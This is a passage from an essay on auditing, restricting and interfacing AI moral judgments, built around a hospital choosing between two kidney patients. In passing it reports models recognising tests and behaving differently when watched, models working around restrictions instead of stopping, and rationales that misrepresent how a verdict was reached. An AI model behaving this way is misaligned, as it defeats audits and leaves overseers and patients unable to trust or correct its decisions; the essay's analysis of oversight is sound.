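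Most models defended themselves well. Judges found at least one failure in 18.2 percent of cells, but two models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8 percent of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for GPT-5.4. Defences usually failed because they gave insufficient grounds, and very rarely because their arguments were irrelevant. Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and more expressions of self-doubt.

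This kind of hedging may not be a fault. A model asked how certain the twenty years are might reply that the estimate is rough and that A's longer wait should perhaps decide the matter, and a committee would want to hear that. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't distinguish a justified concession from an attempt to avoid commitment. A hospital that simply bought the model with the fewest failures might therefore get the one least likely to revise its answer when it should.

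Another reason for caution is that the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested. They agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the 352 disagreements. Chance alone could produce much of that agreement, since two judges who each failed 18.2 percent of defences at random would agree about 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences about as harshly as Claude did, which is reassuring, but both models could miss the same flaws, and comparing their scores would not reveal this.

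An auditor should ask for both a model's reasoning and its justification because the two can differ. The type of argument changed between the two in 20.5 to 42 percent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the reasoning and 16 percent of the justifications, so an auditor who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences. The judges also found the reasoning slightly easier to defend than the justification in all eight models whose reasoning they could score. For Claude and Gemini, however, they saw only a summary of the reasoning.

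### Why a good defence doesn't reveal the cause

The model writes its justification after it has made its choice. If it chose patient B because of the order of the patients on the form, it can still answer every question about years of life, survival rates and fairness, and each answer may be true without revealing why it chose B. Lazar notes that current models can easily produce justifications for any side of a problem.

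An auditor could check how much of a model's moral reasoning score reflects skill at arguing for any given recommendation by having the model also defend the opposite one. If both arguments score equally high, the high score is no evidence of why the model made its original recommendation.

Results from the same research group support this concern. Leading models that could defend their verdicts under questioning failed Libert and colleagues' coherence tests, in which rewording alone could reverse a decision. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that a model that can defend a verdict can't necessarily keep it consistent.

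The procedure is more conclusive when it finds a fault. The judges identified 144 cells in which a model contradicted itself, and a committee shouldn't rely on a contradictory argument, whatever caused the verdict. If the hospital owes A only a sound justification, as Babic and colleagues argue, then testing the justification comes close to meeting that obligation. The auditor would still have to change the extra years and rerun the case to find out whether they produced the recommendation.

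### How much 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose the auditor tests for one failure that everyone recognises, a change in the model's recommendation when only the patient's religion changes. The auditor finds no failures in 3,000 cases. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the sample might have missed failures by chance.

If the model fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n representative and independent cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, the auditor sets this chance at 5 percent:

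(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small failure rates, the solution is very close to

p = 3 ÷ n

If an auditor tests 3,000 cases and finds no failures, the statistical rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. If the rate were higher, the chance of finding no failures would be less than 5 percent. But a model that failed at that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million decisions.

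| Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single hospital will never make a million decisions about kidneys, so 3,000 cases without a failure could be quite reassuring to its committee. A developer whose model gives moral advice to millions of people needs far more evidence to be equally confident that only a handful will receive a bad answer. Even one failure in 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 1,600 in a million.

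### What weakens the limit

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose one real case in a hundred is unusual, perhaps because the patient once donated a kidney to a relative, and the auditor's set contains no such cases. The model could get all the unusual cases wrong, causing 10,000 failures in a million decisions, even though the audit found none. A fair sample of 3,000 would include about 30 unusual cases, but getting all 30 right would only show that the failure rate among unusual patients is below about 10 percent. An auditor who cares about these patients has to deliberately test many more of them and report the result separately.

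The cases also have to be independent. Auditors often create thousands of cases by changing names and ages in a few templates. If an auditor makes 100 versions of each of 30 templates, and the model handles all versions of a template in the same way, the audit contains only 30 independent cases. The upper limit is then roughly 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Libert and colleagues found that success in one scenario didn't predict success in another, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

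Haas and colleagues recommend testing models in situations chosen because the models are likely to fail in them. Such tests are good at exposing weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on them isn't an estimate of how often it will fail in ordinary use. A thorough audit therefore needs a set of difficult cases and a separate sample of ordinary ones.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Changing a recommendation because of a patient's religion is clearly wrong, but many people would accept choosing B over A and many others would not. In experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of about 73 percent of assessors agreed with the majority on which of two answers was better. If an auditor counts a verdict as a failure only when every reviewer rejects it, a report of no failures may leave out thousands of recommendations that a quarter of the reviewers found unacceptable.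 Reviewers also miss some failures, and if they notice only half, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Finding no failures in 3,000 cases would then be consistent with up to 2,000 failures in a million.

Finally, the model has to behave in the audit as it does at work. Natural language autoencoders have already revealed signs that a model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. If the hospital's model treats audited patients more carefully than real ones, the 3,000 cases put an upper bound on its failure rate only in audits, and adding more cases of the same kind would not help. The auditor could use past patient files in their original format, mix these test cases with the hospital's ordinary work, and compare the results with those from obvious tests. A large difference would suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Similar results would not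 rule this out, because the model may have recognised both sets as tests.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The independent evaluator METR has had unusually good access to leading developers. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR reviewed part of another Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate AI research. It published two versions of each review, with an appendix on the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to update the public reports as well.

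METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and involved more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. This arrangement helps protect METR's conclusions from company influence, but readers may be unable to check conclusions that rest on undisclosed evidence.

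Suppose the developer of the hospital's model let an auditor read all its internal test results, but kept the most informative ones out of the published report because they would help competitors. That might be a good reason, but the hospital and its patients would have to trust the auditor's interpretation of evidence that no other outsider could examine.

None of these reviews audited moral reasoning. METR was studying sabotage, rogue agents and the automation of research. Its access could still be a template for moral audits, because an auditor of moral judgments would also need to see raw written reasoning, test internal versions and publish unwelcome conclusions.

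The law gives auditors little help. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires companies to keep their own published safety commitments. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) regard it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A company that promised to test its model's moral judgments but didn't would be breaking the law, but the state might never find out.

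The White House has relied on a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has until December 31, 2026 to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there are no penalties for missing the deadlines.

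Regular outside audits at all six companies would be much better than occasional reviews by invitation. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace one that causes trouble, so an auditor that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. Longer fixed contracts would reduce this pressure, as would letting a public body choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company. The value of the audits will also depend on whether auditors can see unreleased models and raw reasoning, and whether they can publish what they find.

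An auditor could meet every deadline in the accord without testing how a model chooses between two patients. The hospital would therefore have to commission that audit itself and secure the auditor's access before buying the model. Its contract could let the auditor run thousands of cases, read the raw reasoning in confidence and publish the results without the developer's approval. It could also require the developer to announce every update, since each new version would need new tests.

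## What can deployment restrictions achieve when the reasoning stays opaque?

Deployment restrictions limit the damage a bad verdict can do, even when no one knows why the model reached it. If a hospital never lets its model choose between Patients A and B, a hidden bias against older patients can't determine that choice. But the hospital also gives up any good recommendations the model would have made.

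### How a limit works without an explanation

A simple formula separates what restrictions change from what they leave alone:

expected harm = n × p × (1 − c) × h

Here *n* is the number of cases the model handles, *p* is the share it gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that someone catches in time, and *h* is the harm each remaining error does. Better training, or a better understanding of the model, could lower *p*. Restrictions affect the other three. Suppose the model gets 2 percent of cases wrong and nobody knows which ones. If it decides 1,000 cases alone, about 20 errors take effect. If it handles only 100 cases and the committee catches three-quarters of the errors, the expected number of errors that take effect is 0.5.

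The hospital can start by limiting the kinds of decisions the model makes. The model might estimate survival and gather facts from the files, but not weigh B's extra years against A's dependent. Most of its remaining errors would then be factual, and staff could check them. This limit is hard to enforce, because a summary that omits the dependent can determine the outcome as effectively as a ranking.

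Another option is to limit the model's permissions. If it can read files but can't change the waiting list or contact a surgeon, a bad ranking has no effect until a person acts on it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer who watches the footage sees no weapon and does nothing, without needing to know why the system made the mistake. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake could kill someone, and if the weapon were out of its operator's range, nobody could stop it.

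Limiting the number of cases a model handles reduces the number of errors while people are still learning about it. If only one hospital in ten uses the model, patients and doctors can compare that hospital's results with those of the other nine. The limit does not help patients who are treated badly because of the model in the meantime.

Finally, the hospital can keep the model out of decisions that no one can reverse. The model might schedule assessments, where staff can correct a mistake the next morning, but have no part in choosing who receives a kidney. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, so the hospital has to count the patients who die because a restriction slowed a decision.

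### Limits that the model cannot waive

Developers also try to build limits into the model itself. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires a model to fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it.

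If the hospital barred its model from using patients' postcodes, and the model could not rank patients without them, it would have to return no ranking. The committee would then know there was a problem, whereas a ranking that relied on postcodes would look normal. The ban on hidden reasoning is harder to enforce, because a model can write long explanations that misrepresent how it reached its verdict.

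Such a code describes what the developer wants from training, and training may not achieve it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that models sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Limits therefore must not depend on the model's cooperation. If the hospital only instructs the model not to alter the waiting list, the limit fails when the model ignores the instruction. The limit still holds if the model's account can't write to the list and the list accepts changes only from two named members of staff. The hospital still benefits from a model that follows its code, because outside controls can have gaps that nobody has noticed.

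### Widening the model's role in stages

A hospital can start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates, so it doesn't have to choose between full use and a permanent ban. The kidney model might go through the following stages.

| Stage | What the model may do | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Process real files while the committee decides without seeing the output | Irrelevant details don't change its recommendations, and reviewers find no disqualifying errors |
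| Preparation | Gather facts and estimate survival, with staff checking every file | Staff find few omissions, even in unusual cases, and the estimates match what happens to patients |
| Limited advice | Recommend a patient in up to 20 cases a year | Members can defend their decisions without citing the model, and no group of patients fares worse without good reason |
| Wider advice | Recommend a patient in all ordinary cases, while the committee still decides | The hospital keeps reviewing the model and can move it back |

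The silent trial exposes no patient to the model's errors, but only the later stages can test how the committee behaves once it sees the advice.

Before the model takes on a new task, there has to be evidence that it can do that particular task. A year of accurate summaries is little evidence of how well it weighs expected years of life against having a dependent, and no medical result can show what the right weighting is. The people with the authority to set the allocation policy therefore have to approve the model's criteria before it gives any advice.

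The small number of cases is another difficulty. If the hospital finds no failures in its first 20 cases of limited advice, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14 percent, by the same reasoning that auditors apply to clean test results. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 cases without a failure, or 15 years at 20 cases a year. Fifteen hospitals could collect them in one year by pooling their results, but only if they all used the same model version and settings and agreed on what counts as a failure.

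The hospital should write down the conditions for each step before the trial begins. Otherwise, the people who have spent a year installing the model will judge whether the results are good enough. The hospital also needs conditions for moving back to an earlier step. For example, the model could return to the silent trial after a major update, or if changing a patient's religion ever changed a recommendation.

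### What monitoring adds after release

Even a careful trial can't cover everything that happens in ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Monitoring after release can show whether a system works as expected with real users and reveal unforeseen outputs, gradual changes, and side effects of using it in a new setting.

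Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. Monitoring large-scale effects might show that poorer patients across a region were waiting longer, even though no single decision had looked wrong. Reports of individual incidents can easily miss a harm that affects thousands of people slightly.

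Gradual change, or *drift*, can occur because the model changes or because the patients do. To detect it, the hospital needs a baseline and a threshold that triggers a review. Suppose the model recommended the older patient in 40 percent of several thousand trial pairs. In the next 100 real pairs, the share will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. The typical variation is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

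or about 5 percentage points. The hospital might investigate whenever the share falls below 30 percent or rises above 50 percent, which would cause a false alarm in roughly one check out of twenty. A fall to 25 percent would prompt an investigation but wouldn't show whether the model or the patients had changed. Running the same stored files through the model every month would help separate the two, because those files stay the same.

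Neither check shows whether the new recommendations are better or worse. The hospital would need to compare them with correct answers, and Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after release.

The NIST workshops also identified more practical gaps. Human reviewers may not keep up when an organisation expands a system quickly. User surveys tend to attract unhappy users. Some systems seem to behave differently when people are watching them. Employees may put questions to AI services through personal accounts, where the organisation can't see them. Participants also complained that it was often unclear what to do after discovering an anomaly. The hospital should therefore name someone who can withdraw the model the same day, because otherwise monitoring may record harm without stopping it.

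### Decisions that the law keeps for people

The moral case for a human decision can apply even when a machine is accurate, and lawmakers have acted on that idea to different degrees. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must decide. The law covers insurers' reviews of care that doctors request, so it wouldn't stop a hospital's model from choosing between two transplant patients.

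The EU's AI Act takes a broader but weaker approach. Article 14 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is particularly meant for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. The duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

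Article 14 gives people the power to overrule a system but doesn't generally require anyone to examine each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The hospital could adopt the same rule for kidneys. Two committee members would compare A and B separately, because a second signature adds little if the second person simply trusts the first.

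For weapons, a 2023 US Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" gives the military much discretion. Two bills in the US Senate would go further. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force with AI-enabled autonomous weapons. It would also require records of how targets were selected and a new review after any significant change to the AI. The magazine Responsible Statecraft reports that Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require the defense secretary to obtain a joint resolution of Congress to use or field fully autonomous weapons.

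O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a similar requirement for other powerful government uses of AI. Congress would ban AI by default in areas such as prosecutions, criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, with advance exceptions for testing and for some low-risk systems, such as narrow AI. To deploy anything else, the president would submit test results and a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and the changes allowed later. Congress would then vote on that deployment. Its approval could expire after a set time, lapse if the government ignored a safeguard, or expand as confidence in the system grew.

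O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they can refuse unlawful orders. An AI system built to obey wouldn't refuse, and one system might eventually do a whole department's work. Choosing such a system could matter as much as choosing the department's head, whom the Senate already has to confirm. Legislators can't write a statute that anticipates every design choice or defines good character, but they can assess a particular system, much as they assess a nominee.

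A vote like this would give the deployment some democratic legitimacy, but it wouldn't make the system less opaque. Congress would get its own expert office to examine proposals, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, but members would rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else. Because the default is a ban, a deadlocked Congress would also keep out useful systems. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable concern but thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous.

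### When human judgment runs short

Rules that reserve a decision for people assume that those people can give it enough attention. Suppose the transplant committee has six hours a week and needs half an hour to compare two patients properly. It can review 12 recommendations a week. If the model sends 120, the committee has three minutes for each, and its approval soon becomes a formality. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

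Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource. Tiredness, stress and overload use it up, rest restores it, and experienced people need less of it for the same decision. They think the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. People should turn to one when they would otherwise run out of the judgment they need for important decisions and couldn't recover it in time. Even then, people should first look for a more predictable program or colleagues who can help.

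Their main example is a military commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She could let an opaque system analyse some of the incoming intelligence, or intercept missiles and drones, and save her judgment for other decisions. If three kidneys arrived in one night, the hospital's committee could let the model assemble the files so that its members could concentrate on choosing between A and B. On this view, people should delegate work to protect their judgment on the hardest moral questions, which is a good reason not to delegate those questions.

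The same idea helps to set the limits. Someone who understands little about a system should restrict it to a shorter period or a smaller area, and someone without even a minimal understanding of it shouldn't deploy it. If a person has poor judgment, a superior should take the deployment decision away from them. If the person is tired, it may be enough to wait.

Wood and Rebera also suggest a test for unnecessary delegation, meant to stop people from losing skills through lack of practice. It uses an imaginary meter of a person's remaining judgment, which runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who has handed tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to zero, because anyone with plenty left could have done more of the work themselves. Taken literally, the test would be dangerous in a hospital, since a surgeon near zero has little judgment left if another patient deteriorates. No such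 meter exists either, and exhausted people are often poor judges of their own exhaustion. The hospital would do better to fix working hours and caseloads in advance.

People can notice what matters in a situation in ways that no set of rules captures. Wood and Rebera conclude that AI systems can't, and their case for human judgment rests partly on this more doubtful claim. Language models learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote, so the lack of a rulebook doesn't show that a model will miss what a person would notice. The advice about limits doesn't depend on this claim, because a committee with little time should still be careful about relying on a system it doesn't understand.

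The risk that reviewers will approve recommendations without examining them is a reason to send them fewer cases, not to abandon human review. The hospital can limit the model's weekly recommendations to the number the committee can examine properly. It can also test the committee with known errors and count how many it catches. If the committee catches only 10 percent instead of 75, the expected number of missed errors per 100 cases rises from 0.5 to 1.8. The actual number depends on how people respond to advice, so the hospital shouldn't assume that review works just because a person signs every form.

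### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can also lead to deaths. Suppose a sound model would add an average of one year of life per transplant, while a model with a hidden fault would take away three. A hospital that performs 100 transplants a year could follow the model in every case for two years. Or it could follow the model in only 20 cases in the first year, and in every case in the second if a careful review found no fault. Assume the review would reveal the fault, but routine use would not reveal it in either year.

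| Chance of a hidden fault | Expected years of life gained with immediate use | Expected years gained with staged use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 111 |
| 13% | 96 | 97 |
| 30% | −40 | 66 |

In this example, staging saves more years of life than it loses once the chance of a fault exceeds about 13 percent. The hospital can't know the true chance, but it can estimate it better for some tasks than for others. Several of the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested used crude rules to choose between kidney patients, so there is good reason to restrict ranking. A hospital that limited the gathering of test results just as strictly might lose a lot of useful help for very little protection. Counting years of life also leaves out wrongs such as penalising patients for their religion.

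General-purpose models create a different problem, because a limit written for one use may not cover the next. If the hospital bans its model from ranking patients, a doctor could still ask it to summarise "the stronger case", or paste both files into a chatbot on a personal account, where the hospital's permissions and monitoring don't apply. The hospital can close part of this gap by attaching the rule to the decision instead of the product. It could forbid anyone to allocate a kidney on the basis of any AI system's ranking, and require two people to record their own reasons. Similarly, O'Keefe's proposal would ban AI from whole areas of government by default and let Congress prohibit adapting an approved system for riskier purposes.

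Deployment restrictions work best where an institution controls the final act, such as changing a waiting list or firing a weapon. They do much less for someone at home who asks a chatbot whether to donate a kidney to an estranged brother. The chatbot needs no special permissions to influence that choice, and no committee has to approve the answer. The developer could make the model refuse such questions, but then people with nobody else to ask would lose the help.

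## How does the interface affect the way people use a model's moral judgments?

The interface can change how often people follow a model's moral judgments, but researchers haven't found a design that reliably leads people to follow the good ones and reject the bad ones. Explanations are a particular problem because a fluent one can make people more willing to accept a judgment whether or not it is right.

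### What an interface can change

Suppose the hospital's model recommends Patient B. The hospital can't change the model, but it can decide what the clinician sees. The screen might show only "Patient B", or add the reasons for choosing B, or add the strongest objection as well. Or it might give the best case for each patient and no recommendation. The hospital can also require clinicians to choose before they see the recommendation, so that they have an opinion to compare it with, which they may never form if they see the recommendation straight away.

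The interface also determines what people can do about a recommendation they doubt. The clinician might be able to correct a fact and run the case again, or send it to the full committee. Patients A and B never see the screen, so they need a separate way to learn about the decision and challenge it.

### Which advisor do people choose?

An advisor can share your conclusion, your reasons or both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which of these matters to people. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, measured their values with a questionnaire, and showed them eight everyday dilemmas that set one value against another, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

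Each participant read replies from three AI advisors. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement on the questionnaire, the advisor that matched both the participant's decision and reasons recommended going to the party, because being there shows care for the friend. The advisor that matched only the decision also recommended going, but argued that it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The advisor that matched only the reasons recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

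When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision, 40 percent of their choices went to the one that shared their reasons but not their decision, 31 percent to the one that shared both, and 29 percent to the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view that starts from values they already hold.

A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and picked any advisor that recommended what they wanted to do. The advisor that matched only in reasons was also the only one that recommended the option the questionnaire had not predicted. If participants wanted that option in 40 percent of cases and split the other 60 percent evenly between the remaining two advisors, the shares would be 40, 30 and 30 percent, which is almost exactly the result. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a person's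 measured values may not match the decision the person would make. A fourth advisor, recommending the unpredicted option for the other value, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Participants then considered the same three advisors for new tasks, this time with the option to refuse them all. For six situations, such as screening job applicants or responding to an apology, they chose which advisor to consult and which to let act on their behalf. They also decided whether to let an advisor draft replies to five friends. They refused every advisor in 12 percent of choices about consultation, 27 percent of choices about drafting and 38 percent of choices about autonomous action. The comparison between consultation and action is the most informative because both involved the same six situations. Participants no longer preferred the advisor that matched only in reasons, and they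 did not reliably prefer any advisor over the others.

People with stronger preferences between values refused more often. The third of participants who most clearly preferred one value to its rival refused in 17 percent of choices about consultation and 41 percent of choices about drafting. The third with the weakest preferences refused in 5 percent and 16 percent.

All of these choices were hypothetical, so someone who says they would never let an AI system answer an apology might still do so on a busy evening. Stated preferences also can't show whether an advisor improves people's decisions or whether people would notice its mistakes. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat its clinicians' reluctance to hand over decisions as a safeguard, and it still needs enforceable limits on what the model may do.

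### Do people defer to the advice or think about its reasons?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with people in Britain that measured changes in their judgments instead of asking which advisor they preferred.

In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. One concerned a man whose uncle had agreed to buy his old laptop for $200 before an online buyer offered $300. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system, but the supposed source did not significantly affect how much the advice influenced them.

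In the second experiment, 490 people first judged a dilemma and then asked an AI system about other problems. Landes and colleagues had instructed the system to give some of them useless advice. One person whose teammates weren't doing their share got advice to choose an anthem for the project and buy potted plants. People noticed how bad the advice was. But when the system then gave sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people who had received good advice all along.

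The third experiment tested whether the quality of the reasons mattered. The system recommended the selfish option to 663 people, then gave good reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated) or no reasons, only a neutral summary of the dilemma. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Across those two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and treat it cautiously.

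The paper concludes that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. The experiment provides direct evidence about changes in judgment, but less direct evidence of deference. Most people can see why someone would want an extra $100, so a recommendation given without a reason may have prompted participants to think of that reason themselves. The experiment could also have missed a small difference in effect between giving good reasons and giving none. The dilemmas were everyday ones, and nobody checked whether the changes in judgment lasted.

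Another experiment makes the main result more credible. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) gave 1,269 people advice about a moral dilemma and found that they accepted it no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when the advice was attributed to a human moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of the dilemma. A clinician who dreads choosing between two options might welcome any respectable answer, and showing better reasons on the screen might not make the clinician think harder.

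### Why visible reasoning can look authoritative

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displaying a model's written reasoning can encourage people to defer to its moral judgments. The text can read like a person identifying the relevant facts, weighing them and revising an earlier assumption. Readers may take this as a sign that the model understands the problem, even if the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

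According to Lack and colleagues, people defer to a system that seems to think when they also believe it knows better than they do. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since other people can think and we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. People have long believed that machines are precise and objective, which adds to their trust in language models, and written reasoning makes a model's judgment seem humanlike. People may then assume that a system that does one task well can also do related tasks. At the hospital, a clinician who has seen a year of accurate survival estimates might start to trust the model's view of how much survival should count.

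Lack and colleagues argue from earlier research, not a new experiment. They say that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference, and they describe the evidence from general use as largely anecdotal. The clinical evidence they cite is stronger. In one study, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, experienced doctors resisted incorrect advice better than members of the public did.

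They nevertheless recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This goes further than their evidence supports, because some explanations do help people catch mistakes.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

To measure whether an explanation helps, researchers need to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. They chose people who had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

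| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

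The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants rated it the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although another model wrote it afterwards. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly support that, since the full reasoning produced an equally large difference. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a gap of seven points.

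Moral advice often has no agreed answer, so researchers can instead plant a flaw in the reasoning and see who notices. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture, a moral scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict. Participants reported an error in 69 percent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66 percent where it included an invented detail, but only 39 percent where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16 percent of cases where the reasoning was sound.

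People also found errors less often when the reasoning was worded confidently. They found errors 41 percent of the time when it used words such as "obvious", compared with 50 percent when it used cautious words such as "might". The confident wording didn't increase their agreement with the verdict or their reported trust. People who agreed with a verdict were also less likely to report an error, although this correlation doesn't show that agreement caused them to read less carefully.

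Omissions were also the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of six models. So a clinician who already prefers B could read a confident explanation about years of life and not notice that it leaves out A's dependent.

Good evidence on the other side comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30 percent of the time, while those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed its top suggestion 63 to 80 percent of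 the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that the list made other possibilities easier to overlook.

Part of the advantage may have come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of the format was no longer significant among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that visible reasoning always makes experts less critical.

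The radiologists could compare each step with a scan, which probably explains much of the difference between studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. A clinician can check in a minute whether B's file supports an estimate of twenty years. Checking whether those years should outweigh A's dependent means doing the moral reasoning from the beginning, so the explanation saves no effort unless the clinician just accepts it.

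### Does it help to judge first?

A confident suggestion can lead even an expert to make a wrong judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

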